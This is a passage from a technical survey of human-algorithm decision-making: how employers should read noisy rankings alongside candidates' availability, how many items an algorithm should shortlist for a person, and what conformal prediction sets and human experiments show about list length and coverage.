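Many algorithms show only an order, without scores, so there is nothing to average. The hiring model of Donahue and colleagues covers this case. One star candidate is worth v1 and every other candidate is worth v2. The employer sees a noisy ranking and whether each candidate is free or busy (already employed). The star is free with probability p1 and each of the others with a higher probability p2, independently. A busy candidate is worth only 1/γ as much to the employer, because she may well turn down the offer. The employer gets only one pick.

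However long the list is, the decision-maker only needs to compare the highest-ranked free candidate with the highest-ranked busy one. Suppose two busy candidates are ranked third and fifth. The pattern of free and busy candidates would be equally likely whichever of the two was the star, so it gives no reason to prefer the fifth. The third is more likely to be the star because it is ranked higher, and the penalty for being busy is the same for both, so the third is the better choice. The same argument applies to two free candidates.

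One of these two finalists is always ranked first, and the other is in some lower place j. The choice between them depends on whether a difference in status can make up for the difference in rank.

The answer is simplest when the other candidates are worth nothing, so that all that counts is the chance of getting the star and the penalty. Let P(j) be the chance, before the employer looks at anyone's status, that the star is in place j. Learning that the candidate there is busy multiplies the relative weight of that place by (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), and learning that she is free multiplies it by p1/p2. Dividing one by the other gives

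r = [p2/(1 − p2)] / [p1/(1 − p1)],

which measures how much more a busy status points to the star than a free one does. Taking the penalty into account gives R = r/γ. If the others are worth something, the formula becomes

R = r · (v1/γ − v2) / (v1 − v2/γ).

If R is above 1, the employer prefers busy candidates. She passes over a free candidate in first place for a busy one in place j if P(1)/P(j) is at most R. If R is below 1, she prefers free candidates, and she passes over a busy one in first place for a free one in place j if P(1)/P(j) is at most 1/R. Her search window runs from first place to the largest j that meets the condition. She takes the first candidate of her preferred status within the window, or the top-ranked candidate if the window contains none.

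### A worked example

Suppose the star is free with probability 0.2, each other candidate is free with probability 0.6 and worth nothing, and γ = 2. The odds of being free are 1.5 for an ordinary candidate and 0.25 for the star, so r = 6 and R = 3. The employer prefers busy candidates and will search down to the last place where the star's probability of being there is at least a third of its probability of being in first place.

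Donahue and colleagues mostly use the Plackett–Luce model, but the rule is easier to follow with Mallows position probabilities. Under Mallows, P(1)/P(j) is exp(φ(j − 1)), so log probability falls by φ with each step down the list. The employer's private information can offset a drop of up to ln R = 1.10, which justifies going down at most two places when φ = 0.5, one place when φ = 1, and none when φ = 1.2.

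The table below applies this to three candidates with a star worth 100.

| φ | P(1)/P(2) | P(1)/P(3) | Window | Average value, always taking the first | Average value, using the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 3 places | 30.4 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 2 places | 39.9 | 40.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.32 | 11.02 | 1 place | 43.1 | 43.1 |

Suppose φ = 1 and the candidates, in ranked order, are free, busy and free. The chance that the star is ranked first falls from 66.5% to 29.9%, and the chance that she is ranked second rises from 24.5% to 66.0%. Even at half value, the busy candidate is worth 33.0 on average, compared with 29.9 for the top-ranked one. If the order is free, free and busy, the employer should stay with the top candidate because the busy one is ranked too low.

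At φ = 1, the private information raises the average by less than one point, because the top candidate is often busy and the employer then takes her with or without the rule. The gain is larger when the ranking is noisier.

Under the Mallows model, the window doesn't depend on the number of candidates. It does under Plackett–Luce with equally good rivals, where

P(1)/P(j) = (1 + c/(n − 1)) · (1 + c/(n − 2)) · … · (1 + c/(n − j + 1)), with c = exp((v1 − v2)/β) − 1.

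Suppose the star leads by 2β, as in the earlier comparison of the two models. With R = 3, the window is one place for three candidates, two for ten and 17 for a hundred. Among a hundred candidates, the star ranks first only 7% of the time, and second and third place are each nearly as likely, so a fairly weak private signal justifies looking far down the list.

The rule also requires the employer to know r and γ. In the example, she should prefer busy candidates if γ is below 6 and free ones if it is higher. Donahue and colleagues point out that firms may overrate their own appeal. A firm that does this would underestimate γ and might pursue employed candidates who are unlikely to join.

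The value of r depends on how other employers behave. In one of the paper's simulations, ten candidates start out free. In each round, a firm takes the highest-ranked free candidate, and each busy candidate becomes free again with probability 0.4. The star ends up free about 37% of the time and the others about 80%. With γ = 1.5, the best reply in the simulation is to look for a busy candidate in the top three places (the rule itself gives four). If the other firms do that too, the star is free only about 25% of the time and the others about 90%. Being busy is then stronger evidence of quality, and the best reply is to look in about the top five places. So when employers rely on one another's choices, the next employer has more reason to do the same and less reason to trust her own ranking.

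### Why a better ranking can send people further from the top

As the ranking becomes more accurate, P(1)/P(j) rises for every j, so the search window stays the same or shrinks. Donahue and colleagues show that employers may nonetheless choose the top-ranked candidate less often, and may also make more offers to busy candidates.

Raising γ from 2 to 18 in the example shows both effects. A firm might have a γ this high if employed people nearly always refuse its offers. R is now 1/3, and the employer prefers free candidates. The windows are the same as before because 1/R is 3.

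| φ | Window | Picks the top-ranked candidate | Picks a busy candidate | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 places | 52.5% | 12.8% | 13.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 places | 67.8% | 29.4% | 14.1 |
| 1 | 2 places | 63.9% | 30.6% | 16.4 |
| 1.2 | 1 place | 100% | 68.7% | 17.6 |

As φ rises from 0.6 to 1, the window stays at two places. The star, who is usually busy, is in first place more often, so the top-ranked candidate is busy 67% of the time instead of 62%. The employer therefore moves down to second place more often to avoid busy candidates. She also ends up with a busy candidate slightly more often, because the star is more likely to be in the top two, which makes it more likely that both are busy.

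When the window shrinks, the employer has fewer alternatives, so the share of top-ranked picks jumps. Between these jumps, the share declines. The paper proves that greater accuracy always raises the value the employer gets when she follows the rule.

For an employer who prefers free candidates, greater accuracy always means more busy picks, since a better ranking and a smaller window both increase them. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the direction, but the theorem and its proof agree with the table.) For an employer who prefers busy candidates, a better ranking increases busy picks but a smaller window reduces them. With γ = 2, the share of busy picks rises from 84.1% at φ = 0.6 to 85.8% at φ = 1, then falls to 68.7% at φ = 1.2, when she stops searching.

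The drop in top-ranked picks needs a narrower condition. If the employer prefers free candidates and her window stays at k places, it happens exactly when greater accuracy lowers

(1 − p2)^(k−1) · P(star in the first k) − P(1).

This is the usual case, because accuracy tends to raise P(1) by more than it raises the other term. Exceptions can occur when the ranking is very inaccurate and nearly everyone is busy. An employer who prefers busy candidates normally picks the top one more often as the ranking improves, but this can also reverse when the ranking is very inaccurate, for instance if the star is free 90% of the time and the others 95%.

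A company that sells rankings could easily misjudge an update if it measured how often clients choose the top result. Going from φ = 0.6 to φ = 1 would lower that rate from 67.8% to 63.9%, even though the average client would get 16% more value. The extra offers to busy candidates may leave unemployed people waiting longer, but they also give employed people more bargaining power over pay.

### When there is more than one good candidate

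The window rule is exact only when the other candidates are worth nothing. Suppose they are worth 30 each and the star 100, with the same chances of being free as before, γ = 2, and a ranking that is pure noise. If two candidates are busy and one is free, the free one is the best choice, worth 35.4 on average compared with 31.2 for each busy one. If two are free and one is busy, the busy one is best, at 41.3 compared with 38.8. Always preferring free candidates, or always preferring busy ones, would therefore be wrong in one of these cases. A lone busy candidate is probably the star, but when two are busy the employer can't tell which of them is more likely to be the star, and a free candidate is still worth the full 30 if she is ordinary.

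This matters less as the ranking improves. The paper's upper bound on the loss from using the rule is proportional to v2 and to the chance that the star is in neither of the two positions the employer compares. That chance is small when the ranking is accurate.

When quality has many levels, the second free candidate can even be the best choice. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 67 and 0, and the ranking is either perfectly correct (90% of the time) or completely reversed. The best candidate is free with probability 0.1, and each of the other two with probability 0.4. If the employer sees that the first two candidates in the ranking are free and the third is busy, the chance that the ranking is correct falls to 60%. The first candidate is then worth 60 on average and the third at most 40, while the second is worth 67 either way.

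Few real rankings are entirely right or entirely wrong. Donahue and colleagues prove that the decision-maker still only needs to compare the first free candidate with the first busy one, provided that correcting the order of two items never makes a ranking less likely. The Mallows model satisfies this condition, and so do random utility models with Gumbel noise or with symmetric, single-peaked noise such as Gaussian noise.

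Choosing between those two finalists is harder than in the one-star case, because the exact answer requires summing over all possible rankings. The paper proposes an approximation that compares candidates in pairs. For each pair, the employer works out whether she would prefer first place or place j if those two candidates held them, and she chooses the place she prefers for the majority of pairs. This procedure also amounts to a search window that never grows as the ranking becomes more accurate. An employer who searches this way for a free candidate still picks busy candidates more often when the ranking is more accurate, however many levels of quality there are.

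## How many items should the algorithm show?

If the person and the algorithm are about equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the algorithm should usually show more than one item but far fewer than all of them. The best number depends on the noise, how close the other items come to x1, and how much effort it takes the person to read the list.

In the model that Donahue and colleagues set out in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, the algorithm shows its first k of n items as an unordered set, and the person picks from them by her own independent ranking. For the pair to succeed, x1 has to survive two steps:

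P(the pair finds x1) = P(x1 is on the list) × P(the person picks x1, given that it is on the list).

A longer list raises the first factor and lowers the second.

### Three items, two shown

In the running example, we can calculate both factors from the ranking probabilities at φ = 1. The algorithm shows x1 and x2 if it ranks the items x1, x2, x3 (48.6%) or x2, x1, x3 (17.9%), for a total probability of 66.5%. The person picks x1 from those two if her own ranking is x1, x2, x3; x1, x3, x2; or x3, x1, x2, for a total probability of 73.1%. The calculation is the same for the other shortlists.

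| Shortlist | Algorithm shows it | Person picks x1 from it | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| x1 and x3 | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| x2 and x3 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |

The pair therefore finds x1 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for either alone. This 2.8-point gain is close to the maximum possible with three items when both are equally accurate. The gain peaks near φ = 0.86 and falls to 1.0 point at φ = 2, where either alone is already usually right.

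### Matching good events with bad ones

Donahue and colleagues prove that, under the Mallows model, a shortlist of two always helps when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate, however many items there are. Their proof compares the human-algorithm pair with the algorithm alone. A good event is a combination of rankings in which the pair finds the best item, x1, but the algorithm alone misses it. A bad event is one in which the algorithm ranks x1 first but the person picks something else. The pair does better than the algorithm if good events have a higher total probability than bad ones.

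Swapping x1 with the item that the algorithm ranked first, in both rankings, turns a good event into a bad one. This matches every good event with exactly one bad event, so there are equally many of each. If both rankings were pure noise, the good and bad events would cancel out.

With three items there are six matches:

| Good event: algorithm / person | Reversed pairs | Matching bad event: algorithm / person | Reversed pairs |
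|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x1, x3 / x1, x2, x3 | 1 | x1, x2, x3 / x2, x1, x3 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 / x1, x3, x2 | 2 | x1, x2, x3 / x2, x3, x1 | 2 |
| x2, x1, x3 / x3, x1, x2 | 3 | x1, x2, x3 / x3, x2, x1 | 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 / x1, x2, x3 | 2 | x1, x3, x2 / x3, x2, x1 | 4 |
| x3, x1, x2 / x1, x3, x2 | 3 | x1, x3, x2 / x3, x1, x2 | 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 / x2, x1, x3 | 3 | x1, x3, x2 / x2, x3, x1 | 3 |

Each reversed pair in either ranking multiplies the probability by q. In five of the six matches, the good and bad events are equally likely, so the whole gain comes from the fourth row. In that row's good event, the algorithm puts the worst item first and the person has everything in the right order. This happens 3.2% of the time, while the matching bad event, in which the person has everything backwards, happens only 0.4% of the time.

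The argument for longer rankings follows the same steps. With k = 2, x1 must be second in the algorithm's ranking in any good event, so the swap exchanges two neighbours and removes exactly one reversed pair. The person picked x1, so it is ahead of the other item in her ranking, say by d places. Moving x1 back d places adds d reversed pairs, and moving the other item forward past the items in between removes at most d − 1. Her ranking therefore gains at least one reversed pair, which offsets the one removed from the algorithm's ranking. A bad event is thus never more likely than the good event it is matched with, and at least one is strictly less likely.

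The argument fails for k = 3 because x1 may be third in the algorithm's ranking, and the swap can then remove more than one reversed pair.

### Every length between one and all

Later papers closed that gap in other ways. Song and colleagues prove that the person does better with the list than without it for every k strictly between 1 and n, provided that she and the algorithm have the same φ and their central orders agree on every item that has any value to her. Several items may have value, so the result covers more than recovering the top item.

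Shahkar, Song and colleagues, in *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, prove complementarity for every such k under both the Mallows and the Plackett–Luce models. They require the two to have identical noise and a shared central order with x1 in first place. Their Mallows proof also explains where the gain comes from. Let

G(k) = 1 + q + … + q^(k−1).

The person and the algorithm each find x1 with probability 1/G(n) when working alone, and x1 is on the algorithm's list with probability G(k)/G(n). The person therefore breaks even if she picks x1 with probability 1/G(k) when it is listed. That is her chance when the other listed items are the next best, x2 to xk. Sometimes the algorithm lists worse items instead, which she is less likely to mistake for x1, so her average chance is above 1/G(k). In the three-item example, she needs 73.1% to break even and gets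 76.1%, because some lists contain x3 instead of x2.

Shahkar and colleagues show that a list of two can make things worse if both judges share a central order that does not put x1 first, because each judge may throw x1 out. With more than three items, the pair still gains if x1 is second in the shared order, and loses if x1 is in either of the last two places. For example, with four items and φ = 1, the pair finds x1 24.0% of the time if the shared order has it second, compared with 23.7% for either judge alone. If the shared order has x1 third, the pair finds it 6.3% of the time and either judge alone 8.7%.

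### Choosing the length

These theorems say that any intermediate length helps, without saying which is best. For five items at φ = 1, the two factors work out as follows:

| Items shown | x1 is on the list | Person picks x1 if it is there | Pair finds x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 100% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 63.6% | 63.6% |

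Showing two items is best here. The second item raises the chance that x1 is on the list by 23 percentage points, but the third raises it by only nine, and each extra item gives the person another way to choose wrongly.

Under the Mallows model at φ = 1, the best list length is still two, whether there are ten items or a hundred, because the best item, x1, is seldom far down the ranking. More noise favours longer lists. When φ is close to zero, a first-order approximation gives a best length of about √(2(n + 1)) − 1 for n items, which is four items out of ten or 13 out of a hundred. But with that much noise, the person and the algorithm together hardly do better than picking at random.

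Longer lists are more useful when x1 has many equally good rivals. Under Plackett–Luce, let w = exp((v1 − v2)/β), where every rival is worth v2. Then

P(the pair finds x1) = [1 − (n−1)/(n−1+w) · (n−2)/(n−2+w) · … · (n−k)/(n−k+w)] · w/(w + k − 1).

The bracketed term is the chance that x1 is on the list, and the last factor is the chance that the person picks it once it is there. The table uses the same lead of 2β as before, so w = 7.39.

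| Items | Mallows, φ = 1: either alone | Best length | Pair | Plackett–Luce, lead of 2β: either alone | Best length | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.5% | 2 | 69.3% | 79% | 2 | 86% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 2 | 67.9% | 45% | 3 | 68% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 2 | 67.9% | 7% | 12 | 24% |

The gains are much larger under Plackett–Luce. Under Mallows, the algorithm and the person usually go wrong in the same way, by putting x2 first. Under Plackett–Luce, with 99 equally good rivals, the algorithm and the person rarely overrate the same one, so each can screen out the other's mistakes. An employer with a hundred similar applicants therefore has more to gain from a shortlist than a doctor with one likely diagnosis and one obvious alternative.

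All these lengths are fixed in advance. An algorithm that knows when it is unsure could also vary the length from case to case.

### When one of them is more accurate

The algorithm should show one item if it is far more accurate than the person, and every item if it is far less accurate. A shortlist can beat both options only when the algorithm and the person are fairly close in accuracy, and it also matters which of them is more accurate.

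| Algorithm's φ | Person's φ | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Pair, two of three shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 0.77 | 1 | 59.6% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 66.5% | 59.6% | 64.7% |
| perfect | 1 | 100% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| 1 | perfect | 66.5% | 100% | 91.0% |

In the second row, the algorithm is clearly less accurate than the person but still helps her a little. In the third row, their accuracies are swapped, and the pair does worse than the algorithm alone.

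Lowering the algorithm's φ from 1 to 0.77 costs the pair 2.4 points, while lowering the person's costs 4.6. The algorithm only has to get x1 into the first two places, and even at φ = 0.77 it does so 87% of the time, compared with 91% at φ = 1. The person has to put x1 ahead of a specific rival, and her mistakes go straight into the final choice. Donahue and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns: once the algorithm nearly always lists x1, making it more accurate achieves little. It even makes her task harder, because a perfect algorithm always shows x1 next to x2, the item she is most likely to confuse with it. (The inequality printed in the paper's lemma has the roles the wrong way round, but its proof and explanation agree with these numbers.)

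For three items with two shown, the paper gives exact conditions. Write A for exp(φ) of the algorithm and H for exp(φ) of the person. Then

- the pair beats the person alone if A² + AH > H² + H;
- the pair beats the algorithm alone if A(1 + H + H²) < H²(2 + H).

For a person with φ = 1, both conditions hold if the algorithm's φ is between about 0.74 and 1.14. Such algorithms find x1 on their own between 59% and 70% of the time. The second condition fails whenever the algorithm's φ exceeds the person's by more than 0.144, and this margin is widest when the person's φ is almost exactly 1. The amount by which the algorithm's φ can fall below the person's keeps growing as the person becomes more accurate, towards a limit of 0.48. So an expert can gain from an algorithm noticeably less accurate than she is, but a person can improve on a good algorithm's results only if she is nearly as accurate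 as the algorithm or more accurate.

Simulations in the same paper find a similar asymmetry with Gaussian errors and two items shown out of ten.

Shahkar and colleagues looked for the pattern in language models. They tested six older open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with four answers. One model kept its three most probable answers, and another chose among them. Most pairs of different models did worse than the better model alone. The pairs that did better tended to have similar accuracies, with the stronger model making the final choice. Pairing a model with itself raised or lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

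This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the second model never saw the shortened list. The researchers calculated its choice from its probabilities for all four answers, assuming that the ratios between them would stay the same on the shorter list. They say this assumption is almost certainly wrong for real models. The noise came from sampling answers at random, so a model that always gave its most probable answer would gain nothing from working with itself.

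### The effort of reading

In the model so far, the only drawback of a longer list is that the person may pick the wrong item, but a longer list also takes more time to read. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) studies a shopper who describes what she wants to an AI assistant and then chooses from its recommendations. Her search cost is proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, so going from five products to ten adds as much to it as going from ten to twenty.

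Suppose that, in the Plackett–Luce example with a hundred items, finding x1 is worth 1 and the cost of reading k items is 0.05·ln k. The best list length then falls from 12 to 8. If the cost doubles, the algorithm should show a single item, even though that item is x1 only 7% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from the first few items, since a list of five includes x1 20% of the time, compared with 24% for a list of 12.

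In Dong and colleagues' model, the shopper always picks the best product on the list, so if searching took no effort, the list should be as long as possible. The assistant shows several products because its estimate of her taste is inexact. She can improve that estimate by describing what she wants more precisely, but this also takes effort.

The best combination depends on how the assistant picks its recommendations. If it draws them at random according to how likely each is to be her ideal product, she may do best with a partial description and a list of moderate length. If it can give extra weight to her description, then for products with many features she does best to rely entirely on describing or entirely on searching, whichever takes less effort. In one example with 15 features, the paper gives the best length as 15 products, though its stated growth rate of 0.15 per feature would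 give nine or ten.

Public bodies face the same trade-off on a larger scale. *Shortlisting* (Elkind, Han and Xia, 2026) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, lets residents propose projects for part of the city budget. Each round brings in over 1,000 proposals, and volunteers cut them to about 20 for a city-wide vote. A longer ballot is more likely to contain the projects that voters would have chosen from the full set, but it gives them more projects to form an opinion on. *Shortlisting* treats the right length as an open problem.

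A good shortlist may not be the set of items that would win if the shortlist were the final result. Suppose four voters each have a different favourite among projects A, B, C and D, and all of them rank E second. The city will shortlist four projects and then fund two. One standard test of fairness requires a set of four winners to be A, B, C and D, but it also requires any set of two winners to include E. If the city shortlists A, B, C and D, it can no longer fund E.

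### Options that distract

An extra option can also do harm after the person has read it, because they may mistakenly pick it over a better one. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this for users who choose among the answers of several AI models, assuming their choices follow the Plackett–Luce formula.

Suppose β = 1 and the best answer is worth 5. If the only alternative is worth 1, the user picks it about 2% of the time and gets 4.9 on average. If the alternative is worth 4, she picks it 27% of the time and her average falls to 4.7. The worse alternative does little harm because she can usually tell that it is bad. With two options, the most damaging alternative is about 1.28β worse than the best, which is close enough that she sometimes picks it by mistake and far enough that the mistake matters. Donahue and Raghavan prove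 that once an option is within β of the best one, improving it can only help.

They show that whenever the chance of picking an option is proportional to an increasing function of its value, some improvement to an option will lower the average value of the user's pick. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no way of choosing can guarantee that neither improving an option nor adding one ever hurts. If adding options never hurts, the user must have no chance of picking one that is clearly the worst. As that option improves, its chance must at some point rise above zero, and if it is still the worst of the set then, the average falls.

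All this assumes that the randomness in users' choices is error. If a user sometimes picks the "worse" answer because it suits her better that day, she loses nothing. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that improving an option never makes a user worse off when the random part counts as real value to her. Treating the randomness as error is clearly right for diagnoses, but it is harder to say whether it is right for films.

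In top-item recovery the harm is simpler, since any extra option other than x1 can only draw the person away from it. In the Plackett–Luce example with ten items, adding a third item to the list lowers the chance that she picks x1 when it is listed from 88% to 79%. But it also raises the chance that x1 is listed from 71% to 86%, so she is more likely to pick x1 overall. With a fourth item, the chance that she picks x1 when it is listed falls to 71%, while the chance that it is listed rises only to 94%, so her overall chance of picking x1 falls.

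Longer lists may also make the chooser less careful, which would favour shorter lists than these calculations suggest. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) reports some evidence of this from a test in which the language model gpt-5.6-luna was explicitly told to pick the cheapest home from a list. Every home on the list met the requirements, and the cheapest was always included. As the list grew from 10 homes to 80, the share of correct picks fell from 93.7% to 53.5%. Part of such a fall would occur even if the level of noise stayed fixed, because the best item has more rivals on a longer list, and the test cannot separate this effect from lost attention. It also doesn't show how people would perform.

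### Looking beyond the list

If the person could choose an item that wasn't on the list, and always picked her own favourite, the list would make no difference and she would find x1 66.5% of the time in the running example. The entire gain from the list comes from cases where her favourite is missing and she has to choose something else.

Her favourite is missing from the list 18% of the time, and in those cases it is x1 only one time in three. That one-in-three chance holds at any noise level if she and the algorithm are equally accurate, because her ranking the item first and the algorithm ranking it last are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. The item she prefers of the two on the list is x1 in 49% of those cases, so she should choose from the list even if she is free to choose her favourite instead.

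This advice changes if the algorithm is much worse than she is. If her φ is 1 and the algorithm's is below 0.74, she should insist on her favourite, because the pair then no longer does better than she does alone. In practice she may not know either number, and a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis will find it hard to drop it just because a program left it out.

With very long rankings, the comparison with a person choosing alone becomes artificial. In the model, the person ranks all n items, but someone hiring from a thousand applications has no favourite among the 990 she never opened. The list replaces a search she could not have done herself, so its benefit may be much larger than the few points in the three-item example. She could wrongly insist only on applicants she already knew about, such as a former colleague.

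## Should a shortlist grow when the algorithm is unsure?

A shortlist should grow when the algorithm is less reliable than usual but the person is no less reliable. In the running example, suppose half the cases are easy for the algorithm (φ = 2) and half are hard (φ = 0.5), while the person's φ is always 1. The table gives the chance that the pair finds x1.

| Items shown | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
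|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 50.6% | 68.7% |
| 2 | 73.3% | 63.0% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 if easy, 3 if hard | 86.7% | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The best policy here is to let the algorithm decide the easy cases and the person the hard ones, which beats the best fixed shortlist length by about eight points. The gain disappears if the person finds the same cases hard. If her φ is also 2 on easy cases and 0.5 on hard ones, a two-item shortlist is best for both.

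Varying the length also requires a measure of how unsure the algorithm is. Most classifiers attach a probability to each option, but these probabilities are often overconfident. Conformal prediction turns them into lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, even if the probabilities are wrong. Such a list is called a prediction set, and the rate is its coverage.

### Calibrating the list

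*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which requires past cases with known answers that were not used to train the algorithm.

1. For each past case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the algorithm gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For coverage of 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
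4. In a new case, list every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine past cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70. The list therefore includes every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | List |
|---|---|
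| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | A |
| 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | A and B |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | A, B and C |

The guarantee holds because, if the new case arises in the same way as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten scores. It is therefore among the lowest eight 80% of the time, and whenever it is, the right answer is on the list. Bad probabilities make the lists longer but don't invalidate this argument, which fails if the new cases are of a different kind from the old ones.

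Nine past cases are too few for 95% coverage. The formula sets the threshold at the tenth-ranked score, which doesn't exist, so only the full list guarantees that coverage. At least 19 cases are needed. Coverage also varies more when there are few cases. The 80% is an average over possible sets of past cases, and the coverage from any one set has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points with nine cases and 1.3 points with 900.

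### Coverage on average and in each case

A 90% guarantee is an average across cases, not a 90% chance that this patient's list contains her diagnosis. If lists cover 99% of common cases and 54% of rare ones, and one case in five is rare, average coverage is 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes mistakenly call conformal lists "personalized". No method can guarantee coverage in each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise.

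The gap can be very large. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) built lists meant to include the correct species for 90% of plant photographs. The photographs covered 1,081 species, most of them rare in the data.

| Method | Average length | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
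| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

Separate thresholds produce very long lists because any species with fewer than nine calibration photographs has to go on every list to ensure 90% coverage. The third method divides the algorithm's probability for each species by how common that species is, so a rare plant can make the list with a lower probability. This adds one name to the average list and more than halves the number of badly covered species.

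### Why people miss an answer that is on the list

Even with high coverage, the person still has to pick the right answer from the list. Ding and colleagues compare two imaginary users. An expert verifier always recognises the right answer when she sees it, so her success rate equals the coverage. A random guesser picks any listed item with equal probability. If a list of ten contains the right answer 95% of the time, the guesser is right 9.5% of the time. The guesser would do far better with a single suggestion that was right 80% of the time.

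In practice, an algorithm's shortlist often contains options an expert would never consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for cervical cell images with the sets of labels several experts gave. The conformal sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

Raising coverage can make people's decisions worse. If a designer requires equal coverage for every group of people, groups whose cases are harder for the algorithm get longer lists, which are less useful. In the human experiments of *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), people's results were much more closely related to list length and the share of one-item lists than to coverage. The paper therefore recommends equalising one of those two measures across groups instead of coverage.

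### Experiments with people

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) reported the first large experiment and chose the coverage level by how well people did with the lists. They had 2,751 people sort 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories and collected 194,407 answers. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The researchers collected answers for every list that any threshold could produce, in two versions. People had to choose from the list in the strict version, but could also click "Other" and pick any category in the lenient one.

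The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive coverage level. When the right answer was on the list, people were also more likely to find it on a shorter list, except with very easy images.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used this pattern to search for the best threshold quickly. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it, and that someone who misses it would also miss it on a longer list. Trying the middle threshold then reveals what would have happened at about half of the others. Nobody can test the assumption directly, since it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. When they scrambled the answers to violate the assumption, the search did only moderately worse.

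Two trials from 2024 gave people the lists as advice they could ignore. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to get no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set with about the same coverage. Each group had 50 people per task, and the three tasks were naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences.

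Conformal sets beat the fixed list of three on every task, with effects of 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 items, so the trial can't separate the benefit of a shorter list from the benefit of knowing when the model is unsure. Most of the improvement came from sets with only one item, which is better evidence for shortening a list when the algorithm is confident than for lengthening it when it is not. People also tended to struggle with the same examples as the model, and in the three-item example, varying the length helps least when this happens.

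Only the photograph task produced complementarity. On the other two tasks, the model's first answer was right more often than people were with any kind of list. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a much harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 images, 12 of them corrupted with blur, snow or frost. Participants saw no suggestions, one label, ten labels or a conformal set, and could always search for another label. Overall accuracy was 41% without suggestions, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set.

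The similar averages hide large differences between images. On the easy corrupted images, the model's first label was always right, so the other labels could only distract. People were right 89.6% of the time with one label, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with the conformal set. On the hard ones, where the model's first label was nearly always wrong, the results were quite different:

| Average length of the conformal set | No suggestions | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
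|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first row, lengthening the list clearly helped. In the second row, a list of about 91 labels did no better than showing nothing, even though it contained the right label nine times in ten. When people shown a conformal set gave a wrong answer on uncorrupted images, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the displays with one and ten labels included the model's confidence and the conformal sets did not.

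These trials used now-outdated image and text classifiers, so their accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from single answers to sequences of decisions. In its study, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI agent narrowed the available actions, and the player chose among those left. The system learned from play how much to narrow them. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI agent alone, although the agent was far better than unaided players. This shows complementarity in game performance, not in finding a single best item.

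### Must people choose from the list?

The argument for confining people to the list is that they are poor at judging when to leave it. In the running example, a person who always insists on her own favourite gains nothing from the list. Similarly, in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's lenient version, people found the right answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it. Poor judgment about leaving the list explains only part of the strict version's advantage, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, and people can pick those in either version.

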